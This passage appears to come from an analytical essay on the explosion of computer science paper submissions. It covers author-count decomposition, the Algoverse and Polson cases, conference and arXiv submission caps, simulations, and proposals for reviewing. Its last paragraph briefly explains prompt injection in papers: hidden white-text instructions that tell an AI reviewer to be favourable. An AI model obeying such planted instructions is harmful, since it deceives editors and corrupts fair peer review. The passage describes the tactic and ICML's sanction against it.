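*Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the cause of the growth. It uses records from arXiv, DBLP and ICLR to work out whether computer science has more papers because it has more authors or because each author writes more.

A researcher's paper count depends on how co-authored papers are credited. Whole counting gives each co-author credit for a full paper, while fractional counting divides the credit for one paper equally among them. A researcher with one solo paper and one paper written with three others therefore has two papers under whole counting and 1.25 under fractional.

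Fractional counting has the advantage that everyone's credits add up to the actual number of papers. If *P* is the number of papers in a year, *A* the number of authors and *Q* their average fractional output, then

*P* = *A* × *Q*

This is true by definition, so any growth in papers must come from more authors, a higher average or both. Because the two quantities multiply, Li and colleagues compare their growth on a logarithmic scale, where the contributions add up:

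ln(growth in *P*) = ln(growth in *A*) + ln(growth in *Q*)

Between the 2017 and 2025 editions of ICLR, submissions grew 23.9-fold and the number of distinct authors grew 25.0-fold. The authors' share of the growth is therefore

ln 25.0 ÷ ln 23.9 = 3.219 ÷ 3.174 ≈ 101.4%

The share is above 100% because average output fell by about 4.5%, which contributed −1.4%. If average output had stayed at its 2017 level, submissions would have grown 25-fold.

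The average ICLR author was named on 37% more submissions, but the number of authors per paper rose by 44%. As a result, with credit for each paper split among its authors, average output fell.

ICLR was much smaller in 2017, and many of its later authors had probably been publishing elsewhere, so its 25-fold growth doesn't mean that there were 25 times as many AI researchers. arXiv's growth also overstates the increase in research, because researchers became more likely to post their work online. The number of computer science preprints on arXiv grew 12.3-fold between 2010 and 2023, while formal publications in DBLP only doubled.

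The ICLR count also identifies people by name alone. The several researchers called Kevin Zhu would be counted as one person, which makes the number of authors too low. Shared names become more common as a field grows, so the true author share could be a little higher than 101.4%. Counting people more than once because they spell their names in different ways would have the opposite effect.

Li and colleagues find almost the same pattern across arXiv's computer science papers after ChatGPT's release. From 2022 to 2025, growth in the number of authors accounted for 98.9% of the growth in papers, and higher average output for only 1.1%. When they credited each paper only to its first author, growth in the number of authors still accounted for 91.1% and higher output for 8.9%. This second measure is a better test of whether people are writing more papers of their own, because adding co-authors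 doesn't change it.

#### New authors and established ones

An average can stay the same even when individuals change a lot, so Li and colleagues tracked the same authors on arXiv from 2021 to 2025. The last column below is the number of authors in each group multiplied by the change in that group's average.

| Authors in arXiv computer science | Number | Average papers, 2021 | Average papers, 2025 | Change in papers |
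|---|---|---|---|---|
| First appeared after 2021 | 203,928 | – | 0.328 | +66,900 |
| Returned after an absence | 36,574 | – | 0.493 | +18,000 |
| Published in both years | 68,081 | 0.699 | 0.988 | +19,700 |
| Published in 2021 only | 87,539 | 0.342 | – | −29,900 |
| All | | 0.498 | 0.493 | +74,700 |

People who published in both years raised their output by 41%. The overall average didn't rise with it because two-thirds of the authors in 2025 were new, and new authors contribute about a third of a paper each.

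Established authors produced about 19,700 extra papers, or 26% of the net increase. The 1.1% in the first calculation makes their contribution look far smaller, although the periods differ by a year. Both figures are correct, but the 26% is more useful for judging how much busier established researchers have become. Some of the increase would have happened anyway, because doctoral students of 2021 went on to supervise students of their own.

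About three-quarters of the authors who joined arXiv's computer science section between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. But the yearly number of new authors with no earlier publications grew about 21-fold over that period, while the number who had published in computer science before grew sevenfold. Most of Algoverse's students are new authors with no earlier publications.

Every new author is also a potential reviewer. In 2025, 308,583 authors produced about 152,000 preprints. If each preprint needed three reviews, each author would have to write an average of 1.5 reviews, or three hours of work. If only the 68,081 authors who had also published in 2021 were experienced enough to review, each would have to write 6.7. The reviewing workload therefore depends heavily on how many of the newcomers can review well.

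#### Widening gaps

Established authors' output grew very unevenly. Li and colleagues ranked authors by their output in 2018–2020, divided them into 20 equal-sized groups, and followed those who were active in both 2021 and 2025. Inequality in output rose within every group, even though its members had once published similar amounts.

Among the top 5% of authors by first-author papers, the average rose by about a third and the 90th percentile by two-thirds, but the median stayed at two papers a year. A fairly small number of very productive people raised the average. When authors are ranked by fractional output instead, 56% of the top group increased their output and 43% reduced it.

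The most productive authors account for a modest share of the total. When credit for each paper is divided among its authors, 2,512 people had more than four papers' worth of credit in 2025. They were 0.8% of all authors and received 11% of the credit, equivalent to about 17,400 papers.

However, fractional counting probably understates their influence, because it divides credit equally among co-authors and doesn't measure who caused a paper to be written. A laboratory head who signs 30 five-author papers gets credit for six, but more than six of them might not exist without the laboratory. The same is true of any organisation that recruits people to write papers.

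### Algoverse and the "rounding error"

Algoverse is a small example of growth through new authors. Its 60 NeurIPS papers had 230 student authors, or about 0.26 of a paper each, and less if Zhu and the mentors are counted. The average for newcomers on arXiv is slightly higher, at 0.328. By this method, almost all of the programme's growth from seven papers to 60 would count as growth in the number of authors, even though one company organised it.

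Zhu's own total shrinks a great deal under fractional counting. If each of the 113 papers had five authors, Zhu would get credit for 22.6 papers:

113 ÷ 5 = 22.6

Five authors per paper is close to the recent arXiv average of 4.75 for computer science. It may be too low for Algoverse, where a team of three or four students might add both a mentor and Zhu. Dividing the 113 papers by six authors gives 18.8, and dividing by seven gives 16.1.

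Any of these figures would still be exceptional, since only 0.8% of arXiv authors had more than four papers' worth of credit. The comparison is a little unfair because not all workshop papers appear on arXiv. But DBLP lists about 60 preprints from 2025 under Zhu's name, and if each had five authors, he would get credit for about 12 papers, three times the threshold. Fractional counting doesn't measure whether Zhu did an equal share of the work.

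Zhu's description of Algoverse's papers as "a rounding error" and the LessWrong commenter's count at one workshop can both be right, because Zhu and the commenter compared the papers with very different totals.

| Papers | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu's 10 at the workshop the commenter checked | 223 papers at that workshop | 4.5% |
| Algoverse's 7 at the workshop on evaluating language models | 188 posters | 3.7% |
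| Algoverse's 2 at UniReps | 118 papers and abstracts | 1.7% |
| Algoverse's 60, if it had sent them all to the main conference | 21,575 submissions | 0.3% |
| Zhu's claimed 113, if all had been on arXiv | About 152,000 computer science preprints | 0.07% |

"Rounding error" is a fair description for the field as a whole. Even if all 60 papers had gone to the main conference, they would have taken up about 360 of its 129,000 reviewing hours. About 70 programmes of that size would have to submit papers to produce a fifth of the main conference's submissions, so Landymore's suggestion that "people like Zhu" account for the total is hard to support.

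The phrase is misleading for the workshops. When one programme writes about one in 25 of a workshop's papers, the organisers have good reason to ask about the programme's quality, and the reviewers notice the extra work. The commenter may have picked a workshop where Zhu was especially prominent, but the figure is similar for the workshop on evaluating language models.

Zhu's argument also has a more general weakness, which is that almost any single contributor could make it, because the growth consists of a very large number of small contributions. Algoverse's small share is a good answer to the charge that it caused the growth, but it doesn't address criticism of the papers themselves.

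### What language models add

Language models can make researchers more productive by writing and fixing code, summarising earlier work and turning notes into readable English. The evidence that this leads to more papers is fairly good, but the size of the effect is disputed.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 2.1 million preprints to compare researchers' output before and after they began drafting with language models. Output rose by between 23.7% and 89.3%, depending on the field and the author's background.

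They also found that complex writing used to go with better research, but that this relationship was reversed among papers written with language models. The result was an influx of manuscripts with sophisticated language and weak content. This makes reviewing harder, because reviewers can no longer use the quality of the prose to judge quickly how carefully the research was done. However, researchers who used language models cited a wider range of earlier work, including more books and more recent and less-cited papers.

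#### The dispute over the size of the effect

The main objection to the output estimate is about how to date a researcher's first use of a language model. Researchers don't usually announce it, so a study may use the date of their first paper in which a detector finds AI-written text. Li and colleagues, citing Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet's critique of the estimate, warn that this method can pick out periods when researchers were unusually productive anyway.

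Suppose, for example, that someone uses a language model for a fifth of their papers, chosen at random, and it has no effect on how many they write. In a year with one paper, the detector has a 20% chance of finding AI text. In a year with six, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. The first detection therefore tends to fall in a busy year, so the language model appears to have caused the increase from the quieter years before it.

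This could inflate the estimate considerably, but it doesn't show that the true effect is zero. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) addresses the same objection and defends the link between language models and output. Better dating also can't rule out that people who are ambitious or have a deadline coming up adopt new tools sooner and were about to publish more anyway. A convincing test would give some researchers access to language models at random and count their papers a year or two later.

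In *How do we know if writing is AI?*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) ran Pangram's detector on papers in another field, economics, and found almost no AI-written text in those from 2022. Among more recent papers, the detector classed at least one 300-word passage as AI-written in almost half of those on arXiv and about a quarter of the National Bureau of Economic Research's working papers. In an earlier analysis, however, he had found little evidence that AI had caused a boom in the number of economics papers.

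So researchers can adopt language models widely without flooding their field with papers. They may spend the time they save on improving a paper, or writing may never have limited their output. Economists often spend years on a paper, whereas a small AI experiment can take weeks, so a tool that saves a few days makes more difference to the AI researcher.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that the use of language models has so far had a limited systemic impact on science, based on vocabulary, the range of topics within each discipline, and how scientific papers are organised and connected. This doesn't contradict the estimates of higher output, because a field can produce many more papers of much the same kind.

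#### How this fits with the growth in authors

The two studies follow different people, which partly explains why average output has barely moved even if language models raise output by at least 20% or 30%. Kusumegi and colleagues measured individuals who adopted language models, while the arXiv average includes a huge number of newcomers with a fraction of a paper each. The 41% increase among established arXiv authors is well within the range that Kusumegi and colleagues report, but that group also includes people who don't use language models and people who were simply advancing in their careers.

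Language models may also be responsible for some of the new authors. If a student who couldn't have written the code or the English alone publishes a first paper with a model's help, the method counts that as growth in authors. It can't separate that student from one who would have published anyway, so the 98.9% doesn't show that language models had almost no part in the growth after 2022.

They can't explain the earlier growth. Well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the number of papers on arXiv was rising mainly because more people were writing them. Computer science also grew much faster than mathematics over the long run, and growth in the number of authors accounted for 98% of the difference. AI was attracting people for other reasons, including jobs and money.

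The most recent growth may have a different cause. The ICLR figures stop at the 2025 edition, whose deadline was in 2024, and the arXiv figures stop at the end of 2025. Goldsmith-Pinkham finds that AI-written text in economics rose sharply in 2025, when AI agents that can carry out long tasks became available. NeurIPS submissions then rose 42% in 2026. That timing fits a larger role for language models, but a count of the distinct authors on the 30,709 submissions would be better evidence. If the number of authors also rose by about 42%, more people submitting would still explain the growth. If it rose by only 10% or 20%, people must be submitting more papers each.

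### Nicholas Polson's 258 working papers

A 2026 case showed how many papers one researcher can produce with a language model. The economist Jeremy Horpedahl counted the papers on a page in the name of Nicholas Polson, a professor of econometrics and statistics at the University of Chicago's business school. The page is on SSRN, a preprint site used mainly by social scientists. Horpedahl published the total in *Nicholas Polson Has Written Over 200 Academic Papers in 2026 (so far)*.

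As of 26 August, Horpedahl had found 258 working papers from 2026, 104 of them from August, or four a day. Most were of normal length, including some of 27, 32 and 58 pages. For comparison, he counted 15 papers that year by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate whom economists consider extremely prolific.

Horpedahl thought any one of the papers would pass for normal academic work. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, was much more critical after opening an 80-page paper on human relationships that ranged from biology to game theory. On 27 August, he watched the list on SSRN shrink from 259 papers to 99, then 44, then one, before the page disappeared (*The incredible shrinking SSRN page*, 2026). SSRN said it had deleted 257 papers and frozen the account after a surge in uploads, according to Kim Ki-hwan in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (*이게 가능해?… 9개월 동안 논문 200편 작성한 교수*,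 2026).

Li Sihui and An Jiaxin (2026) report in *1个月写104篇论文，这位终身教授的产出速度吓到同行*, an article on the Chinese site ScienceNet, that Polson had not responded publicly by 29 September. They do report a detailed reply from Vadim Sokolov, an engineering professor who co-wrote more than 100 of the papers. Sokolov said many papers had started from existing notes, mathematics, code or drafts, which the authors had developed by using AI repeatedly. He denied that they had simply typed a prompt and uploaded the result. He rejected the description of the papers as fake, but said some might contain errors. He also conceded that the authors had not consistently disclosed their use of AI, and should have done so where it was extensive.

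Even on Sokolov's account, so many papers would have been hard to check carefully. An author who read for eight hours every day from 1 January to 26 August would have had about seven and a half hours for each paper. Polson may have finished much of the underlying work in earlier years, but somebody still had to verify what the language model added.

Unlike Zhu's total, which depends on a large number of students, Polson's depends on an extraordinary output per person. If Polson wrote about 100 of the papers with Sokolov alone and the rest by himself, his fractional output would be about 208 papers. Other co-authors would lower that figure, but it could be much lower and still be several times Zhu's 22.6. Zhu's papers also had to pass workshop review, whereas SSRN doesn't peer-review papers.

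A finance study, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, shows how someone could produce papers in such numbers. The researchers took more than 30,000 possible predictors of stock returns from accounting data and kept the 95 that passed strict tests. They generated a standard report on how well each one worked, then used a language model to help turn the reports into hundreds of complete papers. Most of the work goes into building the system, and each additional paper takes little work after that.

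This method works best where researchers can repeat the same test on many different things. Parts of AI research allow this, since researchers can ask any language model the same standard set of questions. Zhu has said that Algoverse's teams used language models only for tasks such as copy-editing, and there is no public evidence that they produced papers this way.

Mass production by individuals is a poor explanation for the growth in submissions so far, though it is a serious possibility for the future. About 35 people working at Polson's pace could have written all 9,134 submissions that NeurIPS gained between 2025 and 2026, but there is no sign that this happened. At ICLR, fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers in the 2026 cycle, according to Arbuzov and colleagues.

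### Why researchers want more papers

Universities consider publication lists when they hire and promote staff, funders when they award grants, and doctoral programmes when they choose students. Few decision-makers have time to read all of a candidate's papers, so they rely on how many there are and where they were published.

A CV usually counts a co-authored paper as a full paper, which rewards people for sharing authorship. Five researchers who each write one paper alone can list one each, but if they co-author all five, each can list five. Between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, the average output of computer science authors on arXiv rose 53%, from 1.54 papers a year to 2.36, but it fell 15% when credit for each paper was divided among its authors. There can be good scientific reasons for larger teams, such as bigger experiments, but they also lengthen each member's publication list.

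Because peer review involves chance, researchers have another reason to submit more papers. At an acceptance rate of 24.5%, submitting four papers instead of one raises the chance of at least one acceptance to about 68%. Researchers lose little when a paper is rejected, since other people do the reviewing.

Even weak papers can be worth submitting. Arbuzov and colleagues estimated that the weaker half of submissions had a 5% chance of acceptance. At that rate, ten papers would have a 40% chance of producing at least one acceptance, if the decisions were independent. Reviewing them would take 60 hours. The time needed to write ten papers used to be a strong deterrent, but language models have made writing faster without making a proper review any quicker.

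Publishing early can also establish a researcher's claim to an idea. The economist Michael Makowsky speculated that this might explain the Polson papers. He described a practice he called "intellectual squatting", in which a researcher has a language model expand each half-formed idea into a paper so that anyone who later develops the idea properly has to cite the earlier version. Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, repeated the phrase when it noted the removals. Sokolov's reply describes the papers as genuine work.

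Competition can then raise the number of papers expected of everyone. Li and colleagues warn hiring committees and funders against expecting more papers from all candidates just because the average has risen. A committee that used the new average as its benchmark would be asking most candidates to publish as much as a small minority does.

The problem extends beyond AI research. *More Versus Better*, a 2026 report by an editorial task force at the management journal Organization Science, links AI and researchers' incentives to what it calls an emerging crisis in peer review. Kusumegi and colleagues think journals, funders and tenure committees will probably have to change how they evaluate research.

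Committees could ask candidates for their three or four best papers and ignore the rest. That would remove much of the reward for a long list, though committees would have to read the papers. Algoverse's students have a similar incentive to publish earlier in their careers, since one paper can set an applicant apart from classmates who have none. Zhu's incentive differs because a large total also advertises the course.

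## What limits on submissions would change

The submission limits that AI conferences have adopted would have stopped few, if any, of Zhu's 113 papers. They apply to main conference papers, while most of Zhu's were at workshops, and a team can stay within a cap by leaving Zhu's name off its paper. arXiv's penalty for unchecked AI text is a greater risk to someone with so many papers, because it can apply to every co-author.

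### The rules in force

ICLR's 2027 author guidelines limit each person to 20 submissions, only one of which can have no qualified reviewer among its authors. A qualified reviewer must have had at least one paper accepted at any of 25 listed conferences and journals. If someone is still over either limit when full papers are due, the organisers reject the excess submissions at random.

ICLR combines these quotas with reciprocal reviewing, which requires people who submit papers to review some too. Anyone listed on three or more papers must review at least six, and each paper needs a qualified author who has registered to review at least three. Papers written only by newcomers are exempt.

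CVPR, a large computer vision conference, limits each author to 25 submissions. CVPR (2024) announced that it would enforce the limit after the 2025 submission deadline, and Arbuzov and colleagues report the same number for 2027. In 2025, CVPR also required authors to review, with exemptions for parental leave, military service and some authors from other fields. It could reject the papers of any reviewer an area chair had flagged as "highly irresponsible". According to Zhong, 19 papers that would otherwise have been accepted were rejected under this rule.

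AISTATS, a machine learning and statistics conference, allows each author 12 papers in 2027, but only three if they have no past paper at AISTATS, ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS. In 2026, ICML required authors who submitted several papers on related topics to cite and discuss each one in the others. ICML could reject all of an author's papers for breaking this rule.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The limit applies to the person who uploads a paper, not to the other authors, and the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns uploading.

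Earlier in the year, arXiv had announced a one-year ban for submitting a paper with "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors hadn't checked a language model's output. Such evidence includes hallucinated references and leftover chatbot remarks offering to make changes. 404 Media quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, as saying that after the ban, authors can post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted. CERN Courier (2026) gives a milder account from arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, who said that arXiv imposes this condition in a number of cases and typically lifts it after three such papers.

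| Rule | Whom it binds | Workshop papers |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR: 20 papers | Every author | Apparently not covered |
| ICLR: one paper without a qualified reviewer | Every author of such a paper | Apparently not covered |
| ICLR: reciprocal reviewing | Anyone on three or more papers, and one qualified author per paper | Apparently not covered |
| CVPR: 25 papers | Every author | Probably not covered, since enforcement follows the conference's own deadline |
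| AISTATS: 12 papers, or three | Every author, depending on past papers | Apparently not covered |
| arXiv: two a month | The person who uploads the paper | Covered only if someone posts them on arXiv |
| arXiv: one-year ban | Normally all co-authors who agreed to be listed | Covered only if someone posts them on arXiv |

### Zhu's papers under these rules

If Algoverse had sent 89 papers to ICLR's main conference, all with Zhu as an author, the organisers would have rejected 69 at random, leaving each team with a 22% chance of getting any reviews. But if 69 teams had removed Zhu's name before the abstract deadline, all 89 papers could have gone ahead, and the limit would not have reduced the reviewers' workload.

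Zhong suspects that caps mostly change who is listed on a paper, not whether it is submitted. His only direct evidence is that the most prolific ICLR authors are rarely first or last author. The argument is more persuasive for Algoverse, because naming Zhu as an author is reportedly optional. Leaving him off to meet a cap would break the usual authorship rules if he had done enough to be an author, but would make the author list more accurate if he hadn't. A cap would also limit how many papers at one conference he could advertise, which might matter more to him than the reviewing rules do.

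ICLR's one-paper limit would have had even less effect. Most Algoverse students seem to have one paper each, which the limit allows, so 80 teams of newcomers could submit 80 papers. A student with two papers could add a qualified co-author to one. Zhu probably qualifies, because he has papers in the main proceedings of language-processing conferences, several of which are on ICLR's list. The limit would therefore give students more reason to add him as a co-author, on up to 20 papers.

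Reciprocal reviewing wouldn't make up for the extra work. At three reviews each, 20 papers need 60 reviews, but if Zhu were the only qualified author on all of them, he might have to write as few as six. The 54 distinct papers on Algoverse's October 2025 list would need 162 reviews, and if newcomers were the only authors, they wouldn't have to write any.

AISTATS's rule is harder to get around because it depends on each author's own record. A student already on three papers can't submit a fourth by adding a qualified co-author. The rule could also limit Zhu to three papers instead of 12, since his language-processing papers don't count toward his record there and his NeurIPS workshop papers probably don't either.

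Zhu's name is on more than 60 arXiv preprints from 2025. If he had uploaded them all himself, a limit of 24 a year would have kept out more than 36. But any of the students could upload their team's paper. New authors have needed an endorsement from an existing arXiv author since January 2026 (Gault, 2026, on the technology site 404 Media), but a mentor could presumably provide one.

arXiv's monthly limit is much more effective against people who work alone or in pairs. In the eight months that put 258 working papers on Nicholas Polson's SSRN page, it would have let one person upload 16, or two people taking turns 32.

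Zhu would find the one-year ban harder to avoid if he kept his name on so many papers. Russinovich and colleagues estimated that one NeurIPS paper in twenty had hallucinated references. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 60 preprints had them would be about 95% (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). At GPTZero's lower figure of 1.1%, it would be 48%. For an author with two preprints, the chance would be 2% to 10%.

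Those rates are for NeurIPS papers in general, and nobody has shown that any of Zhu's preprints would lead to a ban. arXiv also won't catch every case. The main doubt, raised in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, is that the ban can't be enforced. A careful user can delete the telltale signs without checking anything else. Still, shared responsibility gives people a good reason not to put their names on papers they haven't read closely.

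### The case for limits and the case against

ICLR's organisers argue that a fast-growing field has too few experts to review everything. Early-career researchers may miss common mistakes in experimental design or overrate a finding's novelty. By ICLR's count, about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author who was also reviewing for the conference. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with a reviewer among their authors. Reviewers don't see authors' names, so prejudice against newcomers probably doesn't explain the lower acceptance rate.

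The organisers justified the cap of 20 partly on grounds of authorship. They wrote that they found it hard to imagine how one author could contribute meaningfully to 20 papers, and that a much lower cap would have been defensible. They kept it at 20 to protect students in large groups, who can't always decide whether their supervisor is listed as an author. Fewer than 0.2% of authors had submitted more than 20 papers the year before. Many of them had acceptance rates well below the conference's average, and none had more than 20 papers accepted. Although the organisers were writing about full conference papers, Zhu's total of 113 is more than five times the cap.

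arXiv's case is about its volunteer moderators. Dietterich told Gault that a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up far too much of the moderators' time, which can delay other people's papers by days or weeks. The 40,363 submissions of September 2026 led to almost 9,000 support tickets, or about one for every four or five papers.

Newcomers can reasonably complain about ICLR's approach. A newcomer with two good papers and no qualified co-author must hold back one of them, while an established researcher can submit 20. ICLR's organisers admit that the rules may hurt junior researchers who have good papers left over from earlier rounds of poor reviewing, and researchers from other fields whose past publications aren't on the list.

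They also admit that the one-paper limit gives qualified researchers a reason to offer gift authorships, and they ask people to report such offers. Paid programmes could benefit without breaking any rule, because a mentor who does real work on a student's paper is a proper co-author. Some of Algoverse's listed staff presumably qualify. A student working alone would find it harder to get a qualified co-author, so the limit could increase the advantage of paying.

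Avasthi (2026) objects more broadly that arXiv's limit ties the amount of science on record to the time its moderators have. Avasthi argues that someone with AI tools and laboratory automation can now go from a question to a result in days, and that the work is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the answers. Rejected submissions also count towards the limit, so a moderator's wrong decision uses up half the author's allowance for the month. The objection is stronger for arXiv than for a conference, because arXiv doesn't have a fixed number of places to fill. But moderation takes people's time, and without a limit other authors have to wait.

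arXiv's submissions have not fallen so far. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October, the first month under the limit. That is 4.4% more than in September, although October is a day longer. Growth over the previous two years had averaged about 2.8% a month. One month is too little to show what would have happened without the limit, but it clearly didn't remove a large share of submissions.

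### A simulation of the limits

Arbuzov and colleagues (November 2026) tested limits on conference submissions in the simulation they had fitted to the two NeurIPS consistency experiments. Each simulated paper has a quality score, and each reviewer sees that score plus a random error. They added authors to the simulation, with a correlation of 0.5 between an author's ability and the quality of their papers, and ran the conference for three cycles so that some authors had already had a paper accepted. Correlations of 0.3 and 0.7 led to the same conclusions.

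The cap of 20 would affect so few people that they simulated a much stricter limit instead, under which each lead author submits only the two papers they think are their best. They also simulated ICLR's one-paper limit for newcomers and a rule that admits a paper only if at least one author has a past acceptance.

| Limit | Papers submitted | Reviewing hours per paper written | Share of the top 3% of papers accepted | Blocked papers led by the newest authors |
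|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.0 | 91% | – |
| ICLR's one-paper limit | 96.4% | 5.8 | 89% | 76% |
| Past acceptance required | 90.2% | 5.4 | 84% | 68% |
| Two papers per lead author | 75.6% | 4.5 | 89% | 29% |

ICLR's limit blocks 3.6% of papers and saves about 4% of the hours. If submissions kept growing by 42% a year, as they did at NeurIPS in 2026, they would return to their old level in about five weeks. Under the two-paper limit, this would take about ten months, but some of the best papers by prolific authors would go unread. That limit also depends on authors judging their own work better than reviewers do.

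The newest authors make up about 29% of everyone in the model but lead 76% of the papers that ICLR's limit blocks. The limit doesn't improve the conference's selection, because a past acceptance is a weak sign of an author's ability. After three cycles, authors with an acceptance were on average only about a tenth of a standard deviation more able than the rest, because reviewing was so noisy that many of them had just been luckier.

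These results depend on the assumption that newcomers are as able as everyone else. ICLR's data suggest otherwise, at least for papers with no qualified reviewer among their authors, which did much worse in review. The real limit would probably remove weaker papers than the simulated one did. It would still exclude some good papers, since ICLR's organisers say that many in this group were excellent.

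The estimate of how many papers the limit would block looks sounder. Papers without a reviewer made up 20% of submissions, and about 40% of them, or 8% of all submissions, had authors with more than one such paper. If each of those authors had two, the limit would block half of these papers, or about 4% of submissions, which is close to the simulation's 3.6%.

Even the limit of two papers per person would block very few of Algoverse's papers, because most of them have different lead authors and the organisation keeps recruiting new people.

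### Dividing the cost among co-authors

Caps can also punish people who haven't exceeded them. Suppose a professor is on 21 submissions, each with a different student who has no other paper. To enforce a cap of 20, the organisers have to reject one. Whichever paper they choose, the professor loses about 5% of their submissions and a student loses their only one. *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (Shah, 2026) raises this problem, citing an ICML 2025 analysis of the fairness of desk rejection (rejecting a paper without review).

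Shah's solution is to charge each author less for a paper with more co-authors. Every author starts with a budget of *N*₁, the number of papers that someone who always writes alone may submit. The organisers also choose *N*∞, the most papers that anyone can submit, however many co-authors they have. A paper with *a* authors then costs each of them

*f*(*a*) = *N*₁/*N*∞ + (1 − *N*₁/*N*∞) × 1/*H*ₐ

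where *H*ₐ is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*a*, from which the harmonic quota gets its name. In Shah's example, *N*₁ is 2 and *N*∞ is 20. A paper with five authors has a harmonic number of 137/60, or about 2.28, so it costs each author

0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 2.28 ≈ 0.49

The budget of 2 would allow four such papers, compared with two under a fixed cap of two and ten if each paper's count were split equally among its authors.

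Equal division would let someone submit ten papers instead of two by adding four uninvolved people to each. Shah assumes that the lead author gets 1/*H*ₐ of the credit, which is 44% with five authors. Ten papers would then bring the lead author 4.4 papers' worth of credit, compared with 2 for writing alone. The harmonic quota would allow only four such papers, which bring about 1.75, so adding the names gains nothing.

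The assumption about credit only partly fits AI research, because it gives the smallest share to the last author, who is often the head of the lab.

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), where Shah is an editor-in-chief, has used a version of the quota since July 2026. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports that an author can submit two solo papers a year or nine papers with nine authors each, and that active reviewers can submit twice as many. These generous limits weaken the protection against added names, because nine papers with nine authors bring their lead author 9 ÷ 2.83, or about 3.2 papers' worth of credit, compared with 2 for writing alone.

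With five authors on every paper, Zhu could submit four papers under Shah's example. If TMLR uses Shah's general formula, its settings would let him submit about six a year, or 12 as an active reviewer. Both quotas are much stricter than a cap of 20. But a quota still blocks a whole paper when one author's quota runs out, and a team could avoid that by dropping the author's name.

### A different way to judge papers

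Arbuzov and colleagues think conferences should spend less time on most papers instead of limiting who may submit them. Under their proposal, the conference would handle 1,000 submissions in stages:

1. An AI system checks each paper for clear writing and basic errors of reasoning, and turns back about 200.
2. A language model summarises each remaining paper in a fixed format, and the authors correct the summary.
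3. Each submission names one of its authors as a reader. Readers put sets of ten summaries in order from best to worst, and 20 readers rank each paper.
4. The best 300 papers get three full reviews each, and the conference accepts 245.

Ranking takes about 1,600 hours and the full reviews 1,800, so the total is 3.4 hours per submission instead of six. Allowing about half an hour for the authors to correct each summary raises the total to 3.9 hours, which would still be a large saving. In the simulation, papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% were accepted 95.5% of the time, compared with 74% under the present system.

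No one has measured how well conference authors would rank such summaries. The main simulation assumes that each ranking, and each check by the AI system, is as reliable as one full review today, and that the new readers are as good as current reviewers. At the ALMA observatory, astronomers have ranked more than 8,000 of one another's short proposals, and their rankings were about as consistent as individual panel reviewers' scores. This is encouraging, but applicants for time on a large telescope are probably more experienced than many AI conference authors.

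Under the proposal, Algoverse's 54 papers would supply 54 readers, each with about 3.4 hours of work, whereas ICLR's current rules could exempt all of them. The weakness is that readers would need no previously accepted paper or seniority, so high school students who had just finished a 12-week course could write full reviews of professional researchers' papers.

Most authors would also lose their written reviews, since only the 300 finalists get any. Beginners would miss them most.

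### Asking authors about their own papers

In August 2026, Shah tried questioning authors directly at TMLR. He chose ten papers the journal was about to reject without review and invited their authors to discuss them. One author withdrew the paper, another was too busy and a third missed the appointment. Of the other seven, only one answered every question, as 机器之心 reports. Three could explain the general idea but struggled with technical details. The remaining three couldn't answer basic questions about the problem, the notation or the claimed results, although each was their paper's only author.

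Two authors who had failed the basic questions later sent written answers, which Pangram's detector classed as entirely AI-written. The author who answered every question had made a serious error in a main result, so an author can know a paper well and still get it wrong. Shah picked papers that were already likely to be rejected, so the results don't show how many of all submissions come from authors who can't answer basic questions.

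The same questions could help settle the dispute about Algoverse. If the students could explain their experiments, the charge that they bought their authorship would look much weaker. If Zhu could also explain them, that would be good evidence that he followed the projects closely, but not that he contributed enough to be an author.

The main obstacle to interviews is time. Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers, or about three hours each, so interviews about Algoverse's 54 papers would take roughly 135 to 170 hours. That is too much for a workshop with a month to judge all its submissions, but an organiser could interview a few randomly chosen teams.

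Shah and three colleagues have also developed an automated test, greCAPTCHA, which writes questions from a paper and the author's statement of what they contributed. They tried it on 31 researchers, each of whom answered questions about their own paper and an unfamiliar one. Scores on researchers' own papers were higher than scores on unfamiliar papers in about 90% of comparisons. Even at its best, the test misjudged about 20% of cases. If one in five genuine authors failed and a venue required all four members of a team to pass, about 59% of honest teams would fail (1 − 0.8⁴). Some participants pointed out that a co-author had done the part they were asked about, which would be a common problem on student teams.

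### Screening papers with AI

TMLR now adds an AI-written review to the human ones for each submission. The AI review covers only whether the evidence supports the claims and makes no recommendation. This is a cautious use of AI because an editor can ignore a bad AI review, whereas Arbuzov and colleagues' AI check would turn papers away.

Detectors of AI-written text should not be the only basis for rejecting papers, because their results can change greatly with their settings. 机器之心 reports that NeurIPS ran Pangram on papers submitted to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Pangram gave 42.7% of them an AI score of 90% or more at one setting, but only 12.7% when the organisers changed the length of the passages it examined.

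Authors can also try to fool an AI reviewer. One method is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a paper, for example in white text, for any language model that reads it to be favourable. ICML treats this as abuse and may reject all of the author's papers. This rule deters people who fear getting caught, but it doesn't make the AI reviewer harder to fool.

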